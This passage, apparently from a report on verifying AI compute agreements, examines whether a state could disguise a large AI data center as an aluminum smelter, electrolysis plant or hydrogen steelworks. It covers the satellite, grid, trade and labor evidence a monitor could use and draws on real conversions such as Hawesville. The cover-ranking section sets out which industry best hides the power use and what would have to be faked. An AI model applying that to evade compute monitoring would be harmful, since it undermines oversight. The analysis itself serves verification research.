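Making a tonne of iron takes at least 54 kg of hydrogen, which takes about 2.9 MWh of electricity to produce. Melting the iron in an arc furnace and running other equipment bring the total to about 3.5 MWh per tonne of steel. The shaft furnace that makes the iron runs continuously, so its electrolyzers can draw hundreds of megawatts day and night without arousing suspicion. At 500 MW, such a steelworks would make a believable 1.25 million tonnes or so of steel a year.

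The leading example is the plant Stegra is building at Boden in northern Sweden, with electrolyzers, a shaft furnace and a steel mill on one site. Argus Media gives the first phase as 2.5 million tonnes of steel a year with more than 700 MW of electrolysis. The two figures are consistent. At El Español's figure of 740 MW, electrolyzers running at full power could make about 122,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year, enough for some 2.2 million tonnes of iron, and scrap could supply the rest. The arc furnaces would draw about another 130 MW. If a state declared a works of this size, a monitor could do the same calculation before anyone visited.

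Stegra hasn't finished the plant. During one financing round it reported that more than 60 percent of the project was complete, and it then slowed construction while it looked for money. It raised another €1.4 billion in 2026, which also wasn't enough, and put its timetable under review. The last announced start was early 2027, according to High North News. El Español put the new funding gap at €880 million or more, while SteelOrbis' *Stegra needs at least $2 billion in additional financing* gives a figure about twice as large, citing people familiar with the matter. On November 27, 2026, the Swedish government began assessing whether the state should help, according to SteelOrbis' *Swedish government considers increased state involvement in Stegra amid financing challenges*.

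In December 2026 the best precedent for a 740 MW hydrogen steelworks was still under construction. A monitor should expect genuine projects to run late and sit half finished for a year or more. But a half-finished works needs little electricity, so its operator would have no good explanation for drawing hundreds of megawatts before the shaft furnace was ready.

Few other hydrogen steel projects could be confused with it. The demonstration furnace at Linyi in eastern China has run on pure hydrogen for more than 8,000 hours in total, according to People's Daily Online, so the process works. But large customers are scarce. The IEA found that steelmakers had signed contracts for less than 2 percent of the low-emission hydrogen they had sought through tenders, and that the company behind the largest tender suspended it because the offers were too expensive.

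Connecting a large new plant to the grid can also attract attention. The steelmaker SSAB (2025) is building a mill at Luleå, near Boden, that will melt scrap and fossil-free iron. In June 2025 SSAB postponed the mill's start by a year, to the end of 2029, because the grid companies could not reinforce the transmission lines in time. In Sweden, plans for such lines are public years in advance. A secretive government would publish less, and China may build the lines much faster, but the new towers would still be visible.

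### Hot metal, slag and dust

Steelworks are the easiest of these plants to watch in thermal images. Liquid steel is about 1,600 °C, and slag, the molten rock that floats on it, is nearly as hot. A surface at 1,500 °C radiates about a thousand times as much heat per square meter as one at 40 °C, a typical temperature for the air leaving a data center's coolers. Crews often tip slag into open pits, where it glows until it sets. Satellites used to detect wildfires can also detect heat sources like these, even though their pixels are hundreds of meters wide.

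Commercial images are much sharper. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image with 3.5-meter resolution that SatVu took of a large cryptocurrency mine at Rockdale. The company could tell which chillers, transformers and buildings were active and which were idle. It lists blast furnaces among possible future targets. This is SatVu's claim about its own product, and there is no published trial at a steelworks, but it is plausible because a furnace in use is far hotter than anything at Rockdale.

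A single cold thermal image of a steelworks proves nothing, because arc furnaces stand under a roof, clouds can block the view, and the satellite may pass between two batches. But twenty cold images over two months, with no fresh slag in any of them, would be very hard to explain if the works claimed to make steel every day.

Ordinary photographs taken over time add evidence that a steelworks is operating. A plant making 1.5 million tonnes of steel a year from scrap needs about 4,500 tonnes of scrap a day, and the piles in its yard change shape constantly as cranes feed the furnace. It also produces 150,000 to 225,000 tonnes of slag a year, which trucks carry to heaps or road builders. Filters over the furnace catch 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes of dust a year. The dust contains zinc from galvanized scrap, so recycling companies buy it, and their records would show whether deliveries continued.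 If somebody replaced the furnaces with computers, the scrap would sit and rust, and the slag heap would stop growing.

A steelworks covers several square kilometers, though, and a server hall beside a glowing slag pit looks like any other hall on the site unless the analyst notices its coolers.

### Ranking the three industries as cover

A trace counts as independent here if a state would have to fake or explain it separately from the others. The comparison assumes that each plant draws a constant 500 MW. For steel, it uses a plant that makes its own hydrogen, because an ordinary arc furnace steelworks could not account for that much constant power.

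| Trace | Aluminum smelter | Electrolysis plant | Steelworks with hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk raw material | 600,000 t of alumina | none | about 1.8 million t of iron ore pellets |
| Product | 313,000 t of metal | 83,000 t of hydrogen or 465,000 t of ammonia | 1.25 million t of steel |
| Solid waste | old cell linings | almost none | about 200,000 t of slag, plus dust |
| Gas in the air | CF4 and fluorides | hydrogen leaks | hydrogen leaks |
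| Electrical sign | strong steady magnetic field | none | flicker and hourly drops from the arc furnace |
| Heat | two long warm roofs | coolers, much like a data center's | metal and slag at about 1,500 °C |
| Independent traces | 6 | 2 | 6 |

By this count, an electrolysis plant is clearly the best cover. Its operator has to show only a product and a slight gas leak, and even the product could be hard to trace if the same owner has a refinery. Adding an ammonia plant makes it a worse cover, because the monitor can also check the tanks and cargoes.

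Smelters and hydrogen steelworks both score six, but the count is crude because it gives a faint hydrogen leak the same weight as a million tonnes of steel. The smelter is the better cover. A monitor has to be fairly near a smelter to measure its magnetic field or sample its fluorides, and satellites can see only the ships, stockpiles and warm roofs. A steelworks needs three times as much raw material, and satellites can see its hottest traces. An imitation steelworks would have to fake most of its evidence in the open.

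It also leaves out how many plants of each kind there are, which changes the practical answer. A false smelter in China would sit among many real ones, while a false 500 MW electrolysis plant would be among the largest in the world and would attract engineers, journalists and competitors as well as monitors. But Shanghai Metals Market reports that a company founded in April 2026 has registered a project at Hami in Xinjiang to make 400,000 tonnes of hydrogen a year, which would take about 2,400 MW on average. If even a few projects of that size go ahead, a 500 MW hydrogen plant will no longer stand out.

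## Whether a country's missing metal would be noticed

Patel suggested that China could secretly stop its largest smelter and make up the lost metal at other plants. This would be much harder with a smelter that large than with a smaller one.

### A smelter of five gigawatts

The 5 GW smelter Patel had in mind would make about 3.1 million tonnes a year. Bahrain's smelter, which its operator Alba calls the largest in the world on one site, can make 1.623 million tonnes a year, using about 2.6 GW. The biggest Chinese sites are probably of the same order, so Patel's figure is more plausible for a whole company than for one plant. Weiqiao, a private group in Shandong province, runs several smelters around the city of Binzhou. According to Wood Mackenzie, it had to turn to Yunnan, a southwestern province with plenty of hydropower, to relocate two million tonnes a year of its capacity. Output has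 therefore moved between Chinese sites on nearly the scale Patel imagined, but the move was well known in the trade.

China made a record 45.02 million tonnes of aluminum in 2025, according to Interfax's *Китай в сентябре увеличил выпуск алюминия на 3,1%*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *中国今年原铝产量有望超4600万吨 创历史新高* (2026) that the country is on course to make more than 46 million in 2026. Patel's smelter would make about 7 percent of that, and a 500 MW smelter 0.7 percent.

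Other Chinese smelters have little room to make up the difference. The government limits the country's smelting capacity to 45 million tonnes a year, although Shanghai Metals Market's *September aluminum liquid aluminum falls short of expectations* (2026) puts existing capacity at 46.3 million. The International Aluminium Institute estimates that China made 125,000 tonnes a day in October, or 45.6 million a year. At that rate, the smelters were running at almost 99 percent of capacity, with about 0.7 million tonnes to spare, although the official output figures imply no spare capacity. The 0.7 million tonnes would replace the output of two 500 MW smelters if every cell in the country could run all year, which is unlikely because crews regularly take worn cells out of service.

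China would therefore need about eight new 500 MW smelters to replace the rest of the output from Patel's plant. The producer Wanji planned to take 21 months to bring a new smelter into production, from March 2026 to December 2027, according to Argus Media. China's rules also allow new smelters only as replacements for old ones, and Wanji will demolish its old plant. If the state registered the eight smelters as replacements for the one it had secretly stopped, it would reveal that the old plant was closing. If it didn't, the country's known capacity would rise to almost 49 million tonnes, and analysts would ask why the government had abandoned its limit on capacity.

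If the old smelter kept reporting 3.1 million tonnes and the new ones reported their real output, the national total would be 3.1 million tonnes too high. To keep the total accurate, the other smelters would have to underreport their output by about 7 percent, or by 0.7 percent if the cover were a single 500 MW smelter.

Imported metal could fill the gap without new smelters in China. Chinese companies are building many smelters abroad, and one in Indonesia with a capacity of 480,000 tonnes a year opened in 2025, according to Mining Weekly's *Capped at home, China extends its aluminium dominance abroad* (2026). But the exporting countries would record these shipments, and a monitor could compare their records with China's. Metal already in storage would be harder to trace. About ten years ago, the consultancy HARBOR Aluminum told the US International Trade Commission that world stocks were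 at a record 16 million tonnes, much of it held in places that no exchange or government reported. A stockpile of that size shows that a state could hold enough metal to hide the loss of a 500 MW smelter for years.

### How well anyone knows China's output

The International Aluminium Institute collects voluntary monthly reports from companies on the metal their smelters tap and weigh. It combines the figures by region so that nobody can see what one company produced. The institute has to estimate China's output. Its *Primary Aluminium Production* names four of its sources for this estimate: the research firms Aladdiny, Antaike and CRU, and the China Nonferrous Metals Industry Association. Only CRU is based outside China, so the estimate is less independent of Chinese information than it looks.

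The institute's figure still differs from the official count. China's statistics bureau reported 38.85 million tonnes for the first ten months of 2026. The institute's figure was 37.7 million, according to the Russian trade journal Металлургический бюллетень (*за 10 месяцев 2026 года мировое производство алюминия снизилось еще на 0,6%*, 2026). At that rate, the gap over a full year would be about 1.4 million tonnes, as much as smelters drawing 2.2 GW would produce.

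The gap also varies from month to month. In September the official figure was about 160,000 tonnes higher than the institute's. In October it was about 20,000 tonnes lower than the institute's 3.87 million tonnes (Free Press Journal, *Global Aluminium Production Hits 6.25 Million Tonnes In October*, 2026). A 500 MW smelter makes 26,000 tonnes a month, so its disappearance would be invisible in these figures even if no other plant made up the loss. Patel's smelter makes 260,000 tonnes a month, and the absence of that much metal would probably become obvious within a year.

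The same 500 MW smelter would be much more noticeable almost anywhere else. The table uses the institute's daily rates for October 2026, multiplied by 365.

| Region | Output at the October rate | Share of one 500 MW smelter |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.0 million t a year | 31% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 1.9 million t | 16% |
| North America | 3.9 million t | 8% |
| Gulf states | 4.1 million t | 8% |
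| Europe with Russia | 7.6 million t | 4% |
| China | 45.6 million t | 0.7% |

Alumina figures give a second estimate that is no more precise. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *China's Metallurgical-Grade Alumina Output Rises Slightly in Sept 2026* (2026), Chinese refineries were making about 92 million tonnes of alumina a year for smelters. Smelters running at the October rate would need about 88 million. The other four million tonnes or so must go into stocks or abroad, and that is about seven times what a 500 MW smelter uses in a year. China also imports most of its bauxite, so exporters' customs records help to check how much alumina its refineries can make, but not which smelter received it.

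If other plants made up the loss, none of these totals would change, and only a count of individual plants could show that one had stopped.

### Analysts who count plants

Such counts exist, because traders pay for them. Shanghai Metals Market says it works from public information, market contacts and its own models. Researchers have also published plant lists. *Different technology packages for aluminium smelters worldwide* describes an inventory of 249 smelters and 280 of the fossil-fuel power units that supply them. A monitor could realistically keep a file on each smelter.

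China's 2017 campaign against illegal smelters suggests how much analysts can find out. The government's published lists of approved capacity came to 30 million tonnes a year. A Wood Mackenzie analyst quoted in Mining Weekly's *Fast-growing Chinese aluminium sector attracts increased govt scrutiny* identified another 11 million tonnes of unapproved capacity, including 1.8 million at Weiqiao's plants. Officials then ordered Weiqiao to shut down 2.68 million tonnes of capacity, and the company reported in early August that it had done so, according to Fastmarkets' *2017 REVIEW*.

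The research firm CRU concluded in *Making sense of Chinese aluminium smelter closures* that Hongqiao, Weiqiao's aluminum business, would stop only 1.35 million tonnes of capacity and would meet the rest of the order by counting new capacity that had never started up. The difference between the order and the closures CRU expected was equivalent to more than 2 GW of smelting. This is encouraging for a monitor, though CRU was forecasting the actions of a well-known company that had no military secret to protect. The official check on another producer, Xinfa, was weaker. AlCircle reported in *Government report confirms closing of 530,500 tonnes of illegal aluminium capacity* that a team of safety consultants and local officials confirmed the closures on a visit with the company's chairman.

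Changes at nearby customers could also reveal that a smelter had stopped. In September 2026, 78 percent of China's aluminum left the smelters as liquid metal, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Trucks carry it to nearby factories, which save the cost of melting ingots. New smelters a thousand kilometers away could replace the tonnage but couldn't deliver the metal molten. The factories would have to close or buy ingots and furnaces to melt them, and either change could prompt analysts to ask why.

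### Watching smelters from space

With support from the European Space Agency (ESA), the British company Earth-i set out to measure activity at iron, steel and aluminum plants from satellites, but the resulting service, described in Earth-i's *Savant*, covers copper and nickel smelters. It combines infrared and visible images from several groups of satellites. Analysts map each smelter's furnaces, slag yards and loading areas, and software then checks those areas for heat and other signs of activity. The service marks each site as active or inactive and keeps records from 2016 onward. ESA described weekly collection and analysis in *Satellite video analytics for commodity traders, analysts and planners* (2020), while Earth-i now says it updates its indices daily.

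Earth-i leaves more than 30 smelters out of its copper index because its software can't determine their status reliably, according to its *Savant FAQ*. One of the developers told Reuters in *Satellites to spy on smelters for copper traders* that sunlight reflecting off water can look like a hot furnace. *Savant introduces new methods to detect Copper and Nickel smelter activity* reports that heat readings are inconsistent at about 10 percent of smelters, which the software marked inactive too often, and describes second checks for these sites. If a monitor had the same problem at 10 percent of the 249 aluminum smelters, about 25 working plants could come under suspicion.

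Earth-i doesn't explain why aluminum is no longer included, but the way smelters give off heat is a likely reason. Copper smelters pour glowing slag in the open, whereas an aluminum smelter's heat spreads along the potroom roofs. A public satellite that easily detects a furnace may detect very little heat from those roofs.

This kind of monitoring works for some steel plants. *Satellites and steel decarbonisation* (2024) describes how the research group TransitionZero tracks 345 plants with infrared images from the public satellites Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8. Its analysts outline each blast furnace, coke oven and sinter plant (where ore is baked into lumps) and use its heat to estimate output. At the Gary Works in Indiana, three of four blast furnaces had shut down by May 2020 because of the pandemic, and Climate TRACE, a coalition that includes TransitionZero, could see that the site had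 become much cooler. But the method doesn't track electric arc furnaces, which are the more plausible cover for a data center. Clouds and 20-meter-wide pixels also limit it, and TransitionZero can't properly test its output estimates because steelmakers seldom publish figures for individual plants.

Satellites pass over a site more often than they get a useful view of it. The Sentinel-2 pair returns about every five days, so if a site is cloudy half the time, the pair gets a clear image about every ten days. Weather satellites cover the world daily, and *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions* presents a program that uses daily data to find gas flares and hot industrial sites. But weather satellites have coarse pixels, which are better for detecting a gas flare than a potroom roof.

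### When smelters really stopped

On October 21, 2025, Century Aluminum (2025) announced that an electrical failure had stopped one of the two potlines at its Grundartangi smelter in Iceland, cutting production by about two-thirds. Several transformers had burned out at once, according to *Álverið er nú komið í nær full afköst* (2026) in the local newspaper Skessuhorn. The plant can make 320,000 tonnes a year, so the stopped potline accounted for about 213,000 tonnes of annual production and about 340 MW of electricity demand.

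The loss became public because the plant's owner, Century, is listed in New York and has to tell shareholders about such a loss. Eimskip (2025), the shipping company that carries much of the plant's cargo, warned its own investors the day after Century's announcement and cited it. Eimskip would soon have noticed the missing cargo, but it had no reason to publish anything before its customer did. The market then reacted to Century's announcement, and by February European buyers were paying the highest premium in a year, according to Reuters' *Century's Iceland aluminum smelter to return sooner than expected* (2026).

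Production statistics would not have revealed the stopped potline at Grundartangi. The International Aluminium Institute now publishes one figure for Europe and Russia together, and Grundartangi's lost output was less than 3 percent of it. The potline did not restart until late April, according to Century Aluminum (2026), yet the region's output for the first ten months of 2026 was 5.8 percent higher than a year earlier.

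Larger losses in the Gulf did show up. On March 28, 2026, an Iranian attack forced an emergency shutdown at the Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi, according to Khaleej Times' *EGA restores 25% of Al Taweelah smelter* (2026). Alba shut three of its six potlines because it had trouble getting supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. Those three make about 308,000 tonnes a year, almost exactly the output of a 500 MW smelter. In October the Gulf states' output was still nearly a third lower than a year before, but the regional total couldn't show which plants had stopped. Shanghai Metals Market's *Restoration for one smelter in Middle East Initially Completed* (2026) relied partly on foreign press reports to identify them.

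Al Taweelah also suggests that a state could hardly turn a replaced smelter back into a working one in the few days or weeks before a challenge inspection. Five months after the attack, about 1,000 people had restarted only 315 of the plant's 1,262 cells, though they were also repairing war damage and an intact plant would restart faster.

The closest Chinese case is Yunnan, where low reservoirs led the authorities to ration power to smelters in 2022 and 2023, stopping roughly a million tonnes a year of capacity each time. Traders knew within days, because the grid company sent orders to the plants and the listed owners reported them to the stock exchange. But China's total output rose every year from 2019 to 2025, according to 凤凰网, so the stoppages were not visible in the yearly figures. A data center that secretly replaced a smelter would be harder to notice than rationing. The power would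 keep flowing, so the grid company would send no orders that could leak, and a private or state-controlled owner could say nothing.

Satellites matter most in that situation. In a sales claim about copper, Earth-i's promoters said its service would alert customers before smelters made announcements, which can come many days late, and that private companies need not announce anything, according to miningnews.ir. *Global copper and nickel smelting rebounds in August, satellite data shows* reports that the broker Marex and Earth-i commented on power rationing among copper and nickel smelters during a heatwave in China. However, the cause was already public, and their global copper index still rose that month.

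In a small open country, too many people would know about the missing metal for it to stay secret. Century's Grundartangi smelter in Iceland employs about 670 people, and its stopped potline normally uses around 15 percent of the country's electricity. If Century had secretly filled the potline with servers, Iceland's power use would have looked normal, but its aluminum exports would have fallen by about a quarter, and customers abroad would have noticed.

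Outsiders have fewer ways to check metal output in a closed country. Producers in Iran and North Korea don't report to the International Aluminium Institute, which estimates the output of known plants that send it no figures. It estimated that such plants outside China made 7,500 tonnes a day in October 2026, which would take 4.4 GW of power to smelt. If one of these plants secretly stopped smelting, the institute might keep counting metal that the plant no longer made.

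## Data centers built on and beside smelter sites

Iceland has a reputation as a country where aluminum smelters and data centers grew up side by side, because both need cheap, steady electricity. "Side by side" can mean that a data center is on the site of a closed smelter, next to a working one, or a hundred kilometers away on the same grid. A working smelter next door would best explain a data center's power use, but there is no well-known case of a large data center on the grounds of one. Most real examples are conversions of closed smelters.

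### Iceland's shared grid

Iceland's three smelters, at Grundartangi, Straumsvík and Reyðarfjörður, can together make about 870,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. At 14.5 MWh a tonne, that takes about 12.6 TWh, more than 60 percent of the country's electricity. Iceland's data centers together used roughly 1 TWh a year in the early 2020s, an average of about 115 MW. Straumsvík, the smallest smelter, uses about three times as much as all those data centers did.

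The data centers are also on different sites from the smelters. Verne, one of the main operators, has its campus on a former NATO base at Keflavík, near the international airport. Borealis built at Blönduós in the north, not far from a hydroelectric station. A third company, atNorth, has sites at Akureyri, Reykjanesbær and Hafnarfjörður. The Straumsvík smelter is also in Hafnarfjörður, but the data center there has separate land and a separate owner. A monitor can therefore learn from Iceland that the two industries favor the same kind of power supply, but almost nothing about whether one could pass for the other.

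In 2008 Century Aluminum, which owns Iceland's Grundartangi smelter, began building another at Helguvík, near Keflavík. It abandoned the project with only part of the halls built, because it could not secure enough electricity on acceptable terms, and the smelter never made any metal. An analyst who saw the long, empty buildings in a satellite image might have mistakenly suspected a data center disguised as a smelter. Checking the power supply would have ruled that out, since the halls never drew a smelter's load.

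### Norwegian industrial parks

Norway comes closer to real co-location, though with other industries. At Glomfjord, just north of the Arctic Circle, Norsk Hydro ran a water electrolysis plant of about 135 MW from 1953 to 1991 and used the hydrogen to make fertilizer. Yara still makes fertilizer in the town. Nscale, which rents out AI computing, has a data center at Glomfjord that started at 30 MW, enough for about 27,000 H100-equivalents. The electrolyzers had stopped three decades earlier, so Nscale could use the hydropower that had supplied them but had no working hydrogen plant beside it.

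Norsk Hydro's hydrogen plant at Vemork, near Rjukan in southern Norway, also produced heavy water, and Norwegian saboteurs attacked it during the Second World War. The company demolished the hydrogen building in 1977. Green Mountain later opened a data center at Rjukan that uses the valley's hydropower, but it did not take over the old plant.

Mo i Rana is the most instructive Norwegian site. A former state steelworks there became an industrial park, where a mill still melts scrap in an electric arc furnace and other tenants make alloys. In 2018 the Bitcoin company Bitfury opened a data center in the park that it expected to use about 350 GWh a year, an average of 40 MW. An outsider who saw only the park's total power use would have had trouble separating the data center's share from the furnace's. But the mill and the data center belonged to different companies, and each had to pay for its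 own electricity. Using a steelworks to hide a data center's power use would require one owner, or several owners willing to keep it secret.

Norway's much larger AI project, near Narvik, is on a new site at Kvandal with no old plant beside it. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced it with OpenAI in July 2025, with a first phase of 230 MW. The developers wanted a good grid connection and enough room for a project of that size, and they could get both without a former smelter.

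### Old smelters and Bitcoin

Bitcoin miners moved onto smelter sites before AI companies did. Mining machines can run in rough buildings and tolerate interruptions, so cheap power matters more to miners than almost anything else.

A frequently cited example is the center that BitRiver, a Russian company that houses cryptocurrency-mining machines for customers, opened in the Siberian city of Bratsk in 2019. It grew to about 100 MW. The Bratsk smelter makes about a million tonnes of aluminum a year, which takes around 1,700 MW. Both get their electricity from the region's hydroelectric dams, but that doesn't mean they share a site. BitRiver also wasn't trying to go unnoticed, since it advertised for customers abroad.

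Two American cases are true conversions. The aluminum company Alcoa closed its Massena East smelter in upstate New York in 2014, and the cryptocurrency mining company Coinmint moved into part of the old plant in 2018. Alcoa's Massena West smelter, several kilometers away, kept operating. At Rockdale in Texas, where SatVu later took its thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine, Alcoa stopped smelting in 2008. Cryptocurrency miners arrived about ten years later, attracted by the land and the transmission lines, and one of them, now owned by Riot, built rows of new halls with a capacity of about 700 MW. Both towns had known for years that the smelters were closed.

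Other sites went directly from smelting to data centers. Near Frederick, Maryland, Alcoa shut its Eastalco smelter at the end of 2005 and later demolished it. A developer bought more than 2,000 acres there in 2021 for a data center campus. By then the site was mainly attractive as a large piece of industrial land, and the campus needed a new power supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google planned data centers on a former smelter's land partly because the site came with groundwater rights.

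### Hawesville, Kentucky

The best-documented conversion began in 2026 at Hawesville, a city of about 1,000 people on the Ohio River. Century closed the smelter there, which had run since 1969, in 2022 because of high energy prices, and for more than three years it was unclear whether it would reopen. WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026) reports that people were still discussing a restart a few months before the site was sold.

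Century Aluminum sold its Hawesville smelter site to TeraWulf, a Bitcoin mining company that now develops AI data centers. Century announced the sale on February 2 in *New Digital Infrastructure Campus to Be Built at Hawesville* (2026), which said the site would be used for AI computing. Century kept a 6.8 percent stake. The site covers about 750 acres, more than 250 of them suitable for building. It came with several high-voltage lines and a substation that was still energized, according to tED Magazine's *TeraWulf Acquires Brownfield Sites in Kentucky and Maryland*.

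Most of what outsiders know comes from TeraWulf (2026), an energy plan that the company sent to the state government in August with its power contract attached. Five 161-kilovolt circuits that once served the smelter will supply the data center with up to 482 MW. TeraWulf will pay for any upgrades to the lines. It expects to spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and permanent equipment, and expects its tenant to spend about $10 billion on servers.

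That tenant is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, which signed a 20-year lease in July. News Anyway's *Anthropic Kentucky Data Center Signs 20-Year Lease at Former Smelter Site* (2026) reports that the lease covers 401 MW of IT power, with the first computers due to run in the second half of 2027 and the whole site in early 2028. A month earlier, TeraWulf had told the regulator that the buildings would hold about 370 MW of computing. The site's total power of 482 MW is 1.2 or 1.3 times its IT power, depending on which figure is used, close to the ratio Epoch AI assumes when it works from satellite images.

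401 MW would run about 480,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Colossus 2, or about 310,000 with chips like Amazon's at New Carlisle. The expected $10 billion would buy roughly 320,000 at $31,000 per H100-equivalent. By any of these estimates, one closed smelter of ordinary size will supply a cluster at least three times as powerful as the world's most powerful cluster in September 2024.

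Century plans to build a new smelter with Emirates Global Aluminium at Inola, Oklahoma. It would make 750,000 tonnes a year, about three times Hawesville's capacity, and Niemeyer (2026), in *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*, calls it the first built in the United States since 1980. This resembles the exchange Patel imagined for China, except that every step is public and a new American smelter is so rare that everyone in the industry would notice. China builds smelters far more often, so a new one there would be weaker evidence of what had happened to an old one.

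### Whether the megawatts and the tonnes agree

OKDiario, a Spanish news site, gives Hawesville's capacity as 252,000 tons a year. At a community meeting, TeraWulf said the smelter had used 482 MW continuously. If both figures are right, and the tons are metric:

482 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 252,000 tonnes ≈ 16.8 MWh per tonne

The European average in 2015 was 14.8. An old smelter should be less efficient than average, and the 482 MW would also cover the casthouse and other equipment on the site, but 16.8 is still high. The most likely explanation is that 482 MW was the most the connection could supply, which was somewhat more than the smelter needed. The new contract also lists 482 MW as the customer's maximum demand. The smelter cannot have used that much continuously, because Century ran only part of the plant for several years after 2015.

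If the smelter used between 14.8 and 16 MWh a tonne at full output, it drew an average of 426 to 460 MW. The figures agree to within about 12 percent, which is close enough to confirm that a smelter of this size needs a connection of this size. That margin is a problem for anyone checking a plant from public numbers, because the difference of 22 to 56 MW would power 20,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents. Here, the difference comes only from a rounded description on a slide.

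### Records that stay the same and records that change

The Hawesville contract shows that the grid's paperwork has to change very little when servers replace smelting cells. The data center will receive ordinary alternating current from the same lines and at the same voltage as the smelter did, up to the same limit that TeraWulf gives for the smelter. The regional grid operator, MISO, sets electricity prices at named points on its network, and the one at Hawesville is still named "BREC.Century" in the contract, after the company that sold the site. A monitor with only a network map and a list of connection sizes would conclude that Hawesville was a smelter.

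The utility, Big Rivers, has better information. It owns the meters, and it must find the cause if a customer distorts the current's waveform beyond a set limit or loads the three phases unevenly. A potline's large rectifiers and the power supplies of many thousands of servers distort the current in different patterns. Recordings from before and after a suspected change could therefore help a monitor, if the utility had kept them and was free to share them.

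The smelter's closure also showed in the accounts of Big Rivers, which lost about $10 million a year in payments for the use of its lines, or roughly $40 million by the summer of 2026. If Century had secretly filled the potrooms with servers in 2022 and drawn the same power, those payments and the local school district's tax receipts would have continued. The district levies a 3 percent tax on electricity purchases and expects about $7 million a year from the data center.

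Water and freight records would have changed a great deal. The smelter used 550,000 gallons of water a day, about 2,100 cubic meters, while TeraWulf plans a closed cooling system that takes none from the river. The permit alone would not show this change, because Kentucky has approved withdrawals for the project up to the smelter's historical volume, so a monitor would need readings of the water actually taken. TeraWulf also promises no round-the-clock truck traffic. At full output, the smelter needed about 9,300 tonnes of alumina a week, enough to fill six or seven river barges.

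The number of workers would fall too. The smelter employed more than 600 people. TeraWulf expects to employ 95, including 56 operators or relief operators and only seven IT technicians, and it thinks Anthropic may need up to 95 more. This weakens one assumption behind industrial cover, that many people coming and going would look normal. TeraWulf expects 800 to 1,000 builders during construction, but after they left, a site with 190 workers would be too quiet for a smelter, with a conspicuously empty parking lot.

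These numbers also give a rough idea of how many people would have to keep a secret conversion quiet. The former smelter workers, the builders and the permanent staff at Hawesville come to more than 1,500, before counting suppliers and the utility. One of them, Gary Elder, who worked at the smelter for 40 years, told a public hearing in July that he was worried about electricity bills. However, he had nothing secret to reveal, and he lives in a country where speaking at a hearing is safe.

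### What a stranger could have followed

The public could have followed the Hawesville project almost week by week without access to the site. Century's filing with the US securities regulator was 39 pages long, according to Construction & Demolition Recycling. Boling (2026) used the filing to report the property's size and address in the local newspaper article *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans*. TeraWulf opened a project website on the day of the announcement and held a public meeting three weeks later, which about 200 people attended.

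In March, Construction Owners' *TeraWulf Picks Fluor for Kentucky Data Center Preconstruction* (2026) reported that the engineering company Fluor had begun planning the site. TeraWulf signed its power contract the next day. Kentucky's utility regulator and attorney general then sent the companies two rounds of written questions, and the regulator held a hearing in the county. The job numbers and the cost of the buildings come from the companies' answers. The regulator approved the contract on August 21, despite what Niemeyer describes as residents' strong concerns about bills and the environment. Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, also mentions local opposition.

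TeraWulf has a permit for stormwater from the construction site and another for building in the river's floodplain. It intends to apply for an air permit covering backup generators and fire pumps, neither of which could power a potline. By August, it was monitoring the air during demolition. Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026) reports that by November Fluor had a contract to construct three data center buildings.

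Although this process was unusually open, for five months the public knew that somebody would run AI on the site but not who. The documents still don't state the number or type of chips Anthropic will install, information that an agreement limiting compute would need. A monitor could learn from the permits and contracts that a data center was coming and roughly how large it would be, but would have to go inside to learn about the chips.

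A secretive state would publish none of these documents, but it would still have to do most of the work they describe, and satellites could see much of it. At Hawesville, that work includes demolishing the old structures, laying foundations and putting up three large buildings. TeraWulf rules out evaporative cooling towers, so outdoor coolers will use fans to blow the heat into the air. A large cooler typically removes one or two megawatts of heat, so a 482 MW site needs a few hundred of them, and the smelter had nothing comparable.

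### Whether anyone has put servers in old potrooms

TeraWulf's choice to clear the site and build new halls is some evidence that old smelter halls are poorly suited to AI chips. The company had a clear reason to reuse them if they were suitable, since the buildings and permanent equipment account for more than a quarter of the total investment, a larger share than Patel's estimate implied. But much of that money goes on electrical and cooling equipment, which an empty potroom would not supply. A government in a hurry might also accept worse halls than a commercial developer, which has to satisfy lenders, insurers and a demanding tenant.

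The closest thing to a counterexample is in Beauharnois, near Montreal, where Rio Tinto Alcan stopped electrolysis at its smelter in 2009. According to a text quoted in *New OVH North American DC*, a web-hosting forum thread started by sv01, the company cleaned up the land, demolished obsolete structures and transferred part of the site to the city at the end of 2011. A forum is a weak source, but *OVH.com lays the first brick of its future North American data centre* (2012), by the French hosting company OVH, confirms the transfer and announces the start of work on city-owned land in January 2012. The data center opened a year later.

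Accounts differ on how much of the old plant OVH used. OVH's own announcement describes construction, while EnterpriseTech's *Environmentally-minded European Web-Hosting Company Brings Its Unusual Datacenter Concept To North America* (2013) describes a conversion of the smelter's buildings. OVH's founder, Octave Klaba, told IT World Canada's *Pop quiz* that it was "a very good building for us", old but close to what the company wanted. *OVHcloud reveals story behind its ‘recycled’ data centres* (Alsop, 2024) reports that the former aluminum plant now also assembles all of OVH's servers for North America. OVH clearly reused at least one building, but none of these accounts identifies it as a potroom, and it could have been a casthouse, workshop or store. The previous owner had already demolished part of the plant, possibly including the potrooms.

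The design still resembles a potroom in one way. *OVH Goes Big and Green With New Quebec Data Center* (Verge, 2013) describes a building without air conditioning, where warm air rises and leaves through a central vent in the ceiling. A monitor who looked only for rows of chillers could miss a building like that. But it held ordinary web servers, which give off far less heat than AI chips in the same space. Several years later, Klaba counted about 30,000 of them, out of a planned 360,000. At a few hundred watts each, 30,000 servers need about 10 MW. An AI data center using a smelter's full power supply would have to remove nearly fifty times as much heat.

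Less than two years after the opening, OVH planned to put its next 10,000 servers in containers on open ground because those were faster to install, according to a company text quoted in the forum thread. Space for new construction turned out to be one of the site's main attractions, as it was at Hawesville. There is no confirmed case of a large AI cluster inside former potrooms, so there is no evidence of how long such a conversion would take or what it would look like from above.

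### Alcoa's ten sites

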